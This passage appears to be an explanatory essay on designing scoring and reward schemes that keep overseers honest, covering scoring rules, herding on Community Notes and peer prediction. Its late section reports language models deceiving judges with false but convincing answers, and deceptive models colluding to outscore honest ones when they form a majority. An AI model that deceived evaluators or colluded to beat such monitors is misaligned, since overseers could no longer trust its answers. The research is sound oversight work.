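Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly optimal unless it chooses the winner partly by chance. They propose a lottery in which each of $n$ contestants starts with a $1/n$ chance of winning, and the organiser raises or lowers that chance according to how far the contestant's score is above or below the other contestants' average. In the example above, the first forecaster has a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reports 80%, and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

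However, a single lottery barely favours the better forecaster. If there are many independent events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches certainty.

An oversight pool can become a contest of this kind without offering any prize. If its learning rate is high, nearly all the weight goes to the overseer with the best record. A pool creates the same incentive if it keeps only its top-ranked reviewer or promotes that reviewer to a senior role.

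### Partial feedback and planning ahead

The algorithms so far assume that every overseer reports on every item. If only one overseer is consulted per item to save money, there is no way to see how the others would have done. For this case, Freeman and colleagues could prove only that their truthful algorithm's regret over $T$ items grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, while the best ordinary algorithms achieve $\sqrt{T}$. For a million items, ignoring other factors, these bounds are 10,000 and 1,000.

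Two papers traced the gap to the algorithm. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) proved that the algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$, whatever its settings. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) then showed that a small correction to the algorithm's loss estimates brings regret down to the ordinary rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. It also introduced a new truthful algorithm that reaches the ordinary rate exactly. So when a system consults one overseer at a time, requiring truthfulness needn't worsen the regret rate, at least if overseers look only one item ahead.

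An overseer that plans further ahead may accept a lower weight now for a higher one later. Freeman and colleagues found cases in which their algorithm gives such an overseer a reason to misreport, although the gains were negligible. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) was the first to combine vanishing regret with exact truthfulness for overseers that care about any future item.

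Their algorithm reverses the contest lottery by giving out penalty points. For every past item, it picks one overseer at random and gives that overseer a penalty point with a probability that rises from one half to three quarters as the overseer's loss goes from 0 to 1. The pool then follows the overseer with the fewest points. The algorithm redraws all the points before each decision, so no overseer can benefit from knowing who was lucky earlier.

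The drawback is that the pool uses only one overseer's loss from each item, so regret grows with the square root of the number of overseers instead of the square root of that number's logarithm. For 100 overseers, that factor is 10 instead of about 2. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that every truthful algorithm of this kind has the same drawback, but they haven't proved it.

Their result also assumes that overseers regard the items as unrelated, so that a rival's performance on one does not help predict its performance on the next. Suppose instead that an overseer has a single rival, who either knows a new programming language well or hardly knows it, and that the first code change will show which. If the rival knows the language, the overseer has little chance of being chosen later, whatever it reports now. Its report matters mainly if the rival hardly knows the language, so it should act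 as if the rival is about to make a bad mistake. If it expects the rival to approve the change, that means reporting a lower probability that the change is sound than it believes. Real reviewers have lasting strengths and weaknesses, so the assumption that items are unrelated will often fail.

### Groups that share their weight

Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that proper scoring rules keep even colluding groups honest, but their proof assumes that a group wants to maximize the sum of its members' expected weights, each calculated from that member's own belief. A group whose members share the benefits, or a single actor who controls several overseers, cares instead about the total weight the group will actually have.

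Suppose two overseers have equal weights, and one believes a change has a 40% chance of being sound while the other believes it has an 80% chance. They can report honestly, or they can agree to both report the average, 60%.

| Outcome | Combined squared error, reports of 0.4 and 0.8 | Combined squared error, two reports of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Change is sound | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Change is flawed | 0.80 | 0.72 |

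The two lose less weight by agreeing, whatever happens. The pool's average stays the same, so this decision doesn't change. But the pair gains influence over later decisions at the expense of honest overseers, and their matching reports don't show which of the two had the better judgement.

*Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) shows that overseers who disagree can profit from coordinating in this way under traditional scoring rules. This is true of every strictly proper rule that scores each member separately. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) presents payments that depend on everyone's reports together and leave no group a guaranteed profit. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) also removes the chance for a group to raise its expected total. Both papers design payments for forecasts, and a pool would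 still need to turn these payments into weights that lead to good decisions.

### Overseers with a stake in the decision

These theorems all assume that an overseer wants only weight. Some overseers will care more about the decision itself. For example, a reviewer may want a code change approved because their own project depends on it.

For such an overseer, a proper scoring rule penalizes lying but does not prevent it. Suppose the reviewer believes the change has a 10% chance of being sound but reports 100%. Its expected squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.90. With a learning rate of 0.2, it loses about 16% of its weight on average by lying. The reviewer will lie if it values the approval more than that weight, and it loses nothing by lying if it is about to leave the pool.

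A reviewer loses less weight for lying when the learning rate is lower. At a rate of 0.02, the reviewer loses less than 2% of their weight for the same false report. The designer faces a difficult choice, because a low rate also keeps exaggeration small among overseers who care about their share.

Weather forecasting has a mild version of this problem. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention the "wet bias" of forecasters who serve the public and deliberately overstate small chances of rain because people dislike being surprised by it. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 5% might report 25%. Under squared error, that exaggeration adds only 0.04 to the forecaster's expected loss, which the forecaster may accept in exchange for fewer complaints.

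The regret limits offer some protection because they hold for any set of reports, whatever the motives behind them. If at least one accurate overseer stays honest, the pool's total loss can't go far above that overseer's. But the limit applies only to the total over many items. If it allows an excess loss of 96 over 1,000 code changes, a reviewer with a stake in a few of those changes could push them through while the pool stays well within the limit.

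## Why would an overseer side with the majority against its own judgement?

Consensus scoring rates overseers by how often they agree with the others, so an overseer who wants influence has to predict how the others will vote. Unlike proper scoring rules, it doesn't need an audited answer for each report.

Suppose an overseer is 70% sure that a code change is flawed. It also expects the pool to approve the change with probability 0.75, perhaps because the flaw is easy to miss. If the learning rate is again 0.2 and its own vote is too small to change the decision, it can expect these losses:

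| Report | Expected loss of reputation, with an audit | Expected loss of reputation, with consensus scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 14% | 5% |
| Reject | 6% | 15% |

Approving matches the consensus three times as often as rejecting. After ten such changes, an overseer who always approves keeps about 60% of its reputation on average, and one who always rejects keeps about 20%. The overseer's own 70% confidence in the flaw does not affect the consensus column. Even if it were 99% sure, it would keep more reputation by approving, as long as it still expected the others to approve.

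An overseer gains by hiding its judgement when it has noticed a flaw that the others will probably miss. If most overseers will see the flaw, it can reject the change honestly and still gain.

The same incentive discourages careful checking. In a16z crypto's *The problem with slashing or majority rewards*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Andrew Hall study online organisations that pay members for voting with the majority. Suppose everyone starts out believing that option A is right with probability $q$, and a member can find out the right answer at a cost of $k$. If the other members have all found out, an informed member is sure of the reward, and one who simply guesses A gets it with probability $q$. Finding out is worthwhile only if the reward is at least:

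$$\frac{k}{1-q}$$

If checking costs $11 and a member who doesn't check has a 0.6 chance ($q$) of matching the majority, the reward for matching must be at least $27.50 to make checking worthwhile. In a pool where 90% of code changes are sound, the reward would have to be at least ten times the cost of checking, because a member could approve everything and usually match. Even a large enough reward can fail. If nobody else checks, the majority's vote doesn't depend on the right answer, so checking doesn't help a member match it. If members can see earlier votes, late voters can also copy them instead of checking.

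### Herding when the truth comes out

In economics, *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputation may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In the paper's model, able managers receive related information because it reflects the same truth, while poor managers receive unrelated noise. Disagreeing with a colleague therefore suggests low ability, and a manager who fails along with everyone else can "share the blame" (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*). Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that herding generally arises in the model even when able managers' information is not related in this way.

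Herding can occur even if everyone eventually learns the right answer. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who receives private evidence and makes a report. An evaluator then learns the right answer and revises its opinion of the expert's ability. In the simplest version, the evidence points to one of two answers and is correct with average probability $a$. The expert reports this evidence honestly only if the probability of each answer, before anyone sees evidence, lies between $1-a$ and $a$.

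Suppose an overseer is 70% accurate and 90% of the changes it reviews are sound. If it sees signs of a flaw, the change still has a 79% chance of being sound, so the overseer is most likely to look accurate if it approves, and its warning is lost. If three such overseers independently saw signs of a flaw in the same change, their combined evidence would put the chance of a flaw at 59%, yet each of them would approve.

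These overseers withhold evidence, but each still votes for the answer it thinks is more likely. Under consensus scoring, an overseer may instead vote for an answer it thinks is probably wrong.

Asking overseers to report probabilities doesn't necessarily make them honest. When the evidence can take a continuous range of values, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that complete honesty is impossible for nearly all prior beliefs. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what the evaluator already expected, because an extreme report suggests poor information. Proper scoring rules can still reward honesty because a pool can commit to a scoring formula in advance, whereas the evaluator in this model is free to draw its own conclusions about the expert. A manager who forms a general impression of each code reviewer is more like this evaluator than like the pool.

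The theory can also predict the opposite of herding. Experts who know their own ability may exaggerate if the evaluator takes their reports as honest statements of belief, because more capable experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs. Ottaviani and Sørensen found in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2004) that contests with a single winner also make forecasts too different from one another. Consensus scoring weakens both incentives, because a dissent that proves correct still counts as a mistake unless the pool adopts it.

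*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) tested the theory in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, participants reported more truthfully when the right answer was more uncertain in advance and when evaluators assumed that reports were honest. The experiment also produced two patterns that the standard theory doesn't predict.

### How Community Notes scores its raters

The main field evidence on consensus scoring comes from Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors write notes that add context to possibly misleading posts. Other contributors rate each note as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the system records as 1, 0.5 and 0.

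A plain average would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. The algorithm instead models the rating $r_{un}$ that rater $u$ gives to note $n$ as a sum of four parts:

$$r_{un} \approx \mu + h_u + i_n + f_u g_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, and $h_u$ is how generous or harsh the rater tends to be. $f_u$ and $g_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale, which the algorithm finds from the pattern of ratings and which mostly reflects political viewpoint. Their product is high when the rater and the note are on the same side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after the algorithm adjusts for viewpoint. The version X used in 2022 showed a note publicly if $i_n$ was at least 0.4 and classed it as Not Helpful if $i_n$ was below −0.05.

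Suppose $\mu$ is 0.3 and the raters form two camps, with $f_u$ equal to 1 in one and −1 in the other. If both camps rate a note 1, its helpfulness $i_n$ is 0.7 and it appears. If one camp rates it 1 and the other rates it 0, the best fit is $i_n = 0.2$ and $g_n = 0.5$, so it stays hidden even if the approving camp supplies 80% of the raters. (The example ignores a penalty that keeps the real algorithm's estimates small.) Consensus on Community Notes therefore means agreement across camps, which is harder to obtain than a majority.

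In Community Notes, a rater's helpfulness score is the share of their eligible ratings that matched the note's final status. According to its *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a rating is eligible if the rater submitted it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had a status, so raters can't copy a known result but can still guess it. The algorithm calculates notes' helpfulness twice, and the second round leaves out raters who score below 0.66. A rater with 20 eligible ratings therefore needs at least 14 matches to be included. Rating an abusive note as helpful lowers the score as much as losing ten matches.

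In September 2022, Twitter added a more visible reward, a score called Rating Impact. Twitter announced that new contributors would start at zero and could write notes only after reaching five. Under the rule Social Media Today quotes, the score rises when an early rating matches the status the note later reaches, and falls when the rating is the opposite. MediaPost's *Birdwatch, Twitter's Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Feature, Now Available To All U.S. Users* reported that contributors who lose the right to write because others found too many of their notes unhelpful must earn five more points to regain it.

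Raters earn no points for rating a note that never reaches a status. Notes that divide the camps often remain undecided, so a rater who wants points has reason both to avoid them and to vote with the expected outcome.

### Ratings before and after the rule

In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of behaviour in the public record of ratings. X doesn't release its estimates of raters' viewpoints, so for each week from June 2022 to May 2023, they ran its published code on all the ratings up to that week. They compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022. The "majority" in their results is the larger of the two camps on the viewpoint scale.

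| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters aligned with the majority | 58.4% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between rater–note alignment and ratings, among 1,202 raters active in both periods | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note became Helpful | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note became Helpful | 6.2% | 19.9% |

The correlation measures how well the product $f_u g_n$ predicts the order of the ratings, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Its fall means raters' viewpoints predicted their votes less well. Raters who remained in the minority also moved closer to the centre of the scale, from an average distance of 0.52 to 0.41.

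Notes on both kinds of topic became more likely to succeed, but the increase was larger for uncontroversial topics. The gap widened by 8.8 percentage points in the first 12 weeks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1) and by 11.9 points in the following 14 weeks. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 points relative to other raters, although the total number of notes they rated did not fall.

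Alimohammadi and colleagues explain these changes with a model in which a rater reports a weighted average of their own view and the verdict they expect. For example, a rater whose own view is 0.2 and who expects a verdict of 0.8 reports 0.44 if they give their own view 60% of the weight. If everyone reports their own view, the algorithm's estimates of helpfulness approach the true values as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If raters conform, at least some estimates approach the wrong value, so adding raters doesn't remove the error. Conformity is also hard to detect, because minority raters near the centre start to look like members of the majority.

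### Did Rating Impact cause the change?

Several other things happened around the time Twitter introduced Rating Impact. One was that Twitter relaxed the standard for a Helpful note, which is probably why success rates rose on both kinds of topic. The lower standard could also have widened the gap by itself if more uncontroversial notes than controversial ones had fallen just short of the old standard.

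When Twitter announced Rating Impact, it also promised to admit larger groups of new contributors and make notes more widely visible. In early October, notes became visible to users across the United States (Poynter, 2022). Elon Musk bought Twitter later that month, and the midterm elections were in November. Any of these events could have changed who rated notes, which posts received them and how raters behaved.

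The timing of the rule is also a problem. Twitter did not apply the five-point requirement to contributors admitted before September until December 2022, according to the notice quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* and coverage by Techyes (2022). It exempted those who had already earned a Writing Impact of one. The correlation for the 1,202 established raters covers August to December, so the requirement did not yet apply to many of them for most of the "after" period. They may have reacted earlier, either to the new score or in anticipation of the requirement.

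Community Notes seems to have scored raters by agreement before Rating Impact, since the eligibility rules for the older helpfulness score refer to dates in May 2022. If so, the study measures the effect of strengthening a reward for agreement rather than introducing one.

The correlation could also have fallen because raters stopped voting on party lines and began judging notes on their merits. That would be closer to what Twitter wanted, which was for raters to recognise notes that people on both sides would find helpful. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether raters did this or hid their honest opinions, because nobody recorded what they privately thought.

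The algorithm's average squared error in predicting the following week's ratings also rose by 76%. If raters were matching the verdict they expected from the majority, their ratings should have become easier to predict, unless they disagreed widely about what that verdict would be. An influx of new raters and unfamiliar topics seems at least as likely to explain the rise.

Alimohammadi and colleagues tried to separate changed behaviour from changed membership by comparing established raters with those who joined after 1 October. Between October and January, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 31.4% to 24.8% among established raters, but only from 50.3% to 49.5% among newcomers. This is consistent with established raters adapting to a rule that newcomers had faced from the start. When the analysis used part of X's 2025 code, which is designed to keep the viewpoint scale steadier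 over time, the fall among established raters was only 3.0 points instead of 6.6.

The strongest evidence is the minority raters' retreat from controversial notes, because it comes from comparing two groups over the same weeks. The relaxed standard and the wider audience can explain the retreat only if they affected the groups differently. Musk's purchase could easily have had different effects on the two groups, since people on opposite political sides reacted to it differently. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 14.3 points, based on 1,052 raters, 354 of them in the minority.

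Raters might also avoid controversial notes because they take more effort to rate. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) studies this aversion to effort and finds that when a claim is harder to check, raters more often fault notes for missing key points, but no more often for being incorrect or biased. Effort alone can't explain why behaviour changed in the autumn of 2022, because some claims were hard to check before then too. But a score that rises with every match would make quick, easy notes more attractive, even to a rater who always votes honestly.

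The study therefore makes strategic agreement plausible but does not show how much of the change it caused. Researchers could use the December extension for a cleaner test by comparing established contributors just below five points with those just above. Both groups experienced the same events, but only those below still had to earn the right to write notes. A newer sample would also help, because the programme has grown to roughly 1.3 million contributors, according to ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

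It isn't clear how much accuracy Community Notes gains from scoring raters by consensus. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes to see how polarisation and other biases cause the algorithm to make errors. The results were qualitatively the same with the helpfulness filter, which uses these scores, switched off.

### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

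Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a way to weight raters that doesn't depend on whether they agree with a note's final status. It has four steps:

1. The platform fits the usual model to all the ratings.
2. For each rating, it calculates the residual, which is the difference between the actual rating and the one the model predicts for that rater and that note.
3. It calculates the variance $\sigma_u^2$ of each rater's residuals, which is low if the rater behaves predictably.
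4. It fits the model again, giving each rater a weight of $1/\sigma_u^2$.

A rater whose residuals are typically about 0.1 gets a weight of 100, and one whose residuals are about 0.3 gets a weight of 11. Raters in the minority can keep a high weight because the model already predicts that they will disagree with most others. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that if all raters report honestly and their errors are independent, these weights give the most precise estimates of helpfulness, in large samples, of any fixed weights in the model.

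A test of the method used ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, predicting each week's ratings from earlier data. The mean absolute error was 5.7% lower than with the standard algorithm, and the median was 28% lower. This gap suggests that the method improved typical predictions a lot but did little about the largest errors. The test measured only how well the method predicts ratings, so it can't show that the chosen notes were more accurate. The platform was also still scoring these raters by consensus.

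The method's main weakness is that a predictably dishonest rater also looks stable. Suppose a partisan rates every note purely by which camp it favours. The term $f_u g_n$ captures this habit, so the partisan's residuals come only from differences in helpfulness between notes, which the partisan ignores. If helpfulness typically varies by 0.2 between notes, the partisan's weight is 25. An honest rater who judges quality with a typical error of 0.3 gets a weight of 11. The partisan then has more than twice the honest rater's influence on every estimate of helpfulness, despite providing no information about it.

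*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) makes the same objection to any method that treats consistency as quality, and lists inverse-variance weighting among the natural fixes that fail.

The incentive to conform may also survive as an incentive to match the model's predictions. X publishes its algorithm and its ratings, so a rater could estimate the rating the model predicts for them and submit it, which would keep their residuals small and their weight high. A minority rater would no longer need to imitate the majority, but they would lose weight by departing from the model's prediction, for example by praising a good note from the other side. Alimohammadi and colleagues assume honest reports in their proof and leave the effect on raters' incentives as an open question.

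Goyal and colleagues instead give each rater a quality sensitivity $s_u$ and replace $i_n$ in the model with $s_u i_n$. A rater's sensitivity is high if their votes follow the notes' estimated helpfulness once the model has accounted for the rater's viewpoint and general generosity. Someone who votes purely by viewpoint gets a sensitivity near zero, so they have almost no influence on the helpfulness estimates, however consistently they vote.

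This method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy on heavily rated notes, in a test on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. No independent answers exist, so accuracy was measured as closeness to the method's own estimates from many ratings. In simulated data, where Goyal and colleagues knew which raters were good, ranking raters by the sensitivity placed a good rater above a bad one more than 94% of the time.

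This method handles predictable partisans by returning to a form of consensus scoring. It compares raters with estimates of helpfulness based on everyone's ratings, after removing the effect of political camp. A rater who spots an error that both camps missed would still lose influence for reporting it.

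## Can honesty be rewarded when the truth is rarely known?

Auditing every item would remove most of the reason for strategic agreement, but few pools have the resources to do it. Researchers have proposed two remedies that require less auditing. One is to use peer prediction methods, which score a report by its statistical relation to other overseers' reports and don't need a known right answer. The other is to audit a small share of the items and base the scores on those audits.

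Suppose 20% of code changes are flawed, and two overseers who read carefully each judge 80% of changes correctly, whether sound or flawed, with independent errors. If the pool gives each of them a point whenever they agree, they earn an average of 0.68 points per change by reporting honestly, because both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. If they approve everything without reading, they always agree and earn 1 point per change.

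### Scoring a report as a forecast

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced peer prediction for settings such as eBay, where buyers rate sellers. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied. If eBay paid her for agreeing with the next buyer, she would hide her complaint.

Their method turns each report into a forecast of what another rater will report, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. The rater reports only what she saw, and the system computes the forecast, which requires knowing how common flaws are and how accurate the raters are.

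In the code example, an overseer who sees a flaw is right only half the time, because flawed changes are rare. The other overseer therefore has a 50% chance of approving the same change. If the first overseer sees no flaw, that chance is 76%. The pool treats "reject" as a 50% forecast that the other overseer will approve and "approve" as a 76% forecast, and penalizes each overseer by the squared error.

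| What the overseer sees | Expected error after reporting "reject" | Expected error after reporting "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| No flaw | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The honest report has the smaller error in both rows if the other overseer is honest too. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

Blanket approval is also an equilibrium. If the other overseer approves everything, a report of "approve" has an error of 0.055 every time, while "reject" still has an error of 0.25. Two honest overseers have an average error of 0.20, so both would have lower errors if they agreed to approve everything without reading.

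### Payments that resist collusion

Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, studied this problem using plumbers as an example. A client's report earns money only if it matches another client's report, and a match pays $1.54 for praise and $2.62 for a complaint. If other clients report honestly, a satisfied client expects $1.34 for praise and $0.34 for a complaint, while a dissatisfied client expects $0.60 for praise and $1.60 for a complaint. Honesty earns a dollar more in both cases, but if all clients agree to always complain, each gets $2.62 every time.

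Every payment rule that compares a report with only one other has this weakness. Comparing each report with several others can help. For four clients, Jurca and Faltings calculated payments under which a negative report earns $12.37 if exactly one of the other three reports is positive, and a positive report earns $6.29 if exactly two of the others are positive. Clients earn nothing if they all give the same answer, so they have no reason to do so.

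How much collusion such payments can withstand depends on what the colluders can do.

| Who colludes, and how | What the payments can achieve |
|---|---|
| Everyone, but all must follow the same rule | Honesty is the only stable rule, if there are enough reports |
| Everyone, with a different role for each | At least one dishonest arrangement is always stable |
| Up to half of the reporters, without sharing money | Honesty is each colluder's best choice |
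| One actor with several accounts | The actor earns most when the accounts' combined reports are honest |

In 5,000 simulated problems for the third case, the payments became very expensive once more than a third of the reporters colluded. In the last case, the payments usually worked even if the actor controlled all but one reporter, but their cost rose steeply once the actor had more than half of the accounts.

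The result for fake accounts depends on the strong assumptions that each account brings its own observation of the product and that the actor cares only about the payments. Both fail when someone opens ten accounts to push a bad code change through, because that person has at most one observation and a strong interest in the decision.

### A test with trick-or-treaters

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction in an online experiment with almost 2,000 players. In the game's story, children visit one of two houses, which give out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each player secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays them according to how their claim compares with the other players' claims. Players were in groups of three or four and played 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to one another but saw a summary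 of earlier claims.

Under the first payment rule, players earned $1.50 a round if everyone claimed M&M's, and $0.91 on average if everyone was honest. The share of groups in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while at most 5% of groups ended up honest. A second rule paid the same for agreeing on either sweet, which should have made it harder for groups to settle on one, but 36% still settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet.

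Two further rules compared each player's claim with those of all three other players, like the payments for four plumbing clients. Under one, unanimous claims paid each player $0.80, but a player who broke away from the group would get $0.90. The other paid only $0.15 for unanimous claims, compared with an average of $0.50 for honesty. Both rules discouraged blanket claims, but no group became honest. Under the more complicated rule, more than half the players seemed to choose almost at random.

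A final set of players received a flat $0.90 a round, whatever they claimed. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round.

Flat pay still may not work for overseers. The players already knew which sweet they had, so honesty took no effort, while a code reviewer has to read the code first. The players on flat pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, which may have made them less inclined to look for a strategy. But the experiment shows that people can find a profitable dishonest arrangement without talking, and that removing the arrangement doesn't necessarily make them honest.

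Other experiments have had better results. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) mentions one in which uninformative reports did not appear to be a problem. The paper points out that participants had many possible answers, which makes coordinating on one harder. Approve-or-reject decisions are closer to the choice between two sweets, because they have only two possible answers.

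### Comparing reports across items

A newer kind of peer prediction relies on overseers judging many items. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a mechanism that rewards two overseers for agreeing on the same item, then subtracts the agreement their general habits would predict. The mechanism estimates that expected agreement by comparing one overseer's reports on some items with the other's reports on different items.

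In the code example, each honest overseer approves 68% of changes and rejects 32%. Their reports on two unrelated changes therefore match with probability 0.68² + 0.32², or 0.565.

| Strategy of both overseers | Agreement on the same change | Agreement on different changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.565 | 0.115 |
| Approve everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Approve 80% of changes at random | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |

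The subtraction also rewards honest rejections. An overseer who sees a flaw expects a 50% chance that the other overseer will reject the change, compared with 32% for an ordinary change. Rejecting therefore earns 0.18 points on average, and approving loses 0.18.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. If each item has even a small chance of having a trustworthy overseer, honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium, even if the others don't know who the trustworthy overseers are. The method also requires no prior knowledge of anyone's accuracy.

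However, the reward for honesty can be small. If a share $q$ of items is flawed and each overseer has an accuracy of $p$, the average score for honest work is:

$$2q(1-q)(2p-1)^2$$

If only 2% of changes are flawed instead of 20%, an honest overseer's average score falls from 0.115 to 0.014. Individual scores are also noisy. When the pool subtracts one comparison at a time, each score is 1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.68. Even with 20% of changes flawed, an honest overseer needs roughly 140 scores before their average is two standard errors above zero, so they could do a lot of careful work before the reward became noticeable.

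Shnayder and colleagues extended the method to questions with more than two answers. On a five-point scale, for example, when one overseer gives a 4, a colleague may be more likely than usual to give a 4 or a 5. Their version, Correlated Agreement, counts two reports as a match if seeing one makes the other more likely, even if they aren't identical. The designer needs to know which pairs of answers are related, but not how strongly, and can learn this from the reports if there are enough items.

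Under Correlated Agreement, no strategy earns a higher reward than honesty, and reporting without looking at the items always earns a lower one. Some other strategies can earn the same reward as honesty. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that honesty is strictly best only if no two answers have the same pattern of relations. For example, if a 4 and a 5 both match the same answers, an overseer can report one in place of the other without losing any reward.

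### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Two overseers can still agree without judging the quality of a change. Suppose half of all changes are longer than 100 lines, and length has nothing to do with whether a change is flawed. If both overseers reject the long changes and approve the short ones, their verdicts always match on the same change and match half the time on different changes. They score 0.5 by checking only the length, more than four times what they would score by honest work.

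*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that no method can guarantee that honesty is the most profitable equilibrium if it uses only the overseers' reports, without advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed. Such a method can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about something irrelevant. The paper's main example is students who mark one another's essays, and who can see an essay's length or its grammatical mistakes without reading it properly.

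The overseers don't have to plan this. If several of them already use length as a shortcut, the scores will favour those who rely on it most consistently.

Peer prediction can also penalize an honest overseer who knows more than the others. The overseer from the previous section is 70% sure that a change is flawed but expects a 75% chance that the pool will approve it. If other overseers reject 32% of all changes, the 25% chance that they reject this one is lower than usual. Under the method of Dasgupta and Ghosh, rejecting the change then loses 0.07 points on average, and approving it gains 0.07.

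Their proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that all items look alike in advance and that overseers who see a flaw make the same kind of observation. Under those assumptions, an overseer who sees a flaw always has more reason to expect that others will see one. An overseer who sees a subtle flaw that most others miss can have less reason to expect this, and a pool most needs honest dissenters for flaws of this kind.

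### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Their method works in four steps:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant is to give the answer it gave.
3. The expert makes the estimate again after reading a second participant's answer.
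4. The second participant earns a score for how much its answer improved the estimate.

If $A_s$ is the answer the expert reads and $A_t$ is the answer it tries to predict, the score is:

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

For example, an answer that raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 40% earns log 2, or about 0.69. The subtraction removes credit for what was already predictable, as in the method of Dasgupta and Ghosh. The expert doesn't decide which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the participants.

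The tests used about 37,000 questions from 85 subject areas, and models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. To study deception, Qiu and colleagues instructed some copies of a model to write false but convincing answers. They then checked how well the scores separated these copies from honest ones, and compared the results with those of an AI judge that simply marked each answer from 1 to 10.

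The AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold, and it generally detected deception better as the difference grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the question itself and relies more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more. They found a similar trend with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training, without instructions to deceive.

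The separation was far from perfect on individual questions. In direct comparisons between an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models.

In the training experiment, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it next to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on scores from a 7-billion-parameter AI judge worked less well.

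The choice of expert matters a great deal, however. The next table shows the correlation between the scores and whether the answers were correct.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low, partly because the scores vary continuously while an answer is either right or wrong. But with the two largest experts, correct answers tended to score slightly lower than incorrect ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers, so a pool that used their method would still need some audits.

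The method also worked better in science and mathematics than in other subjects. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. However, mathematics is also where the method is least needed, because answers there are comparatively easy to check by other means.

Collusion remains a problem. In groups of four participants with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored lower than honest ones when they were a minority, but higher when they made up at least half the group. A much smaller expert did better, although its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. The proofs that honesty is the best strategy cover only a participant who deceives alone.

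### Audits with flat pay

A pool that can audit some items has to decide how to score the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare using peer prediction on the unaudited items with giving everyone the same reward for them, whatever they reported.

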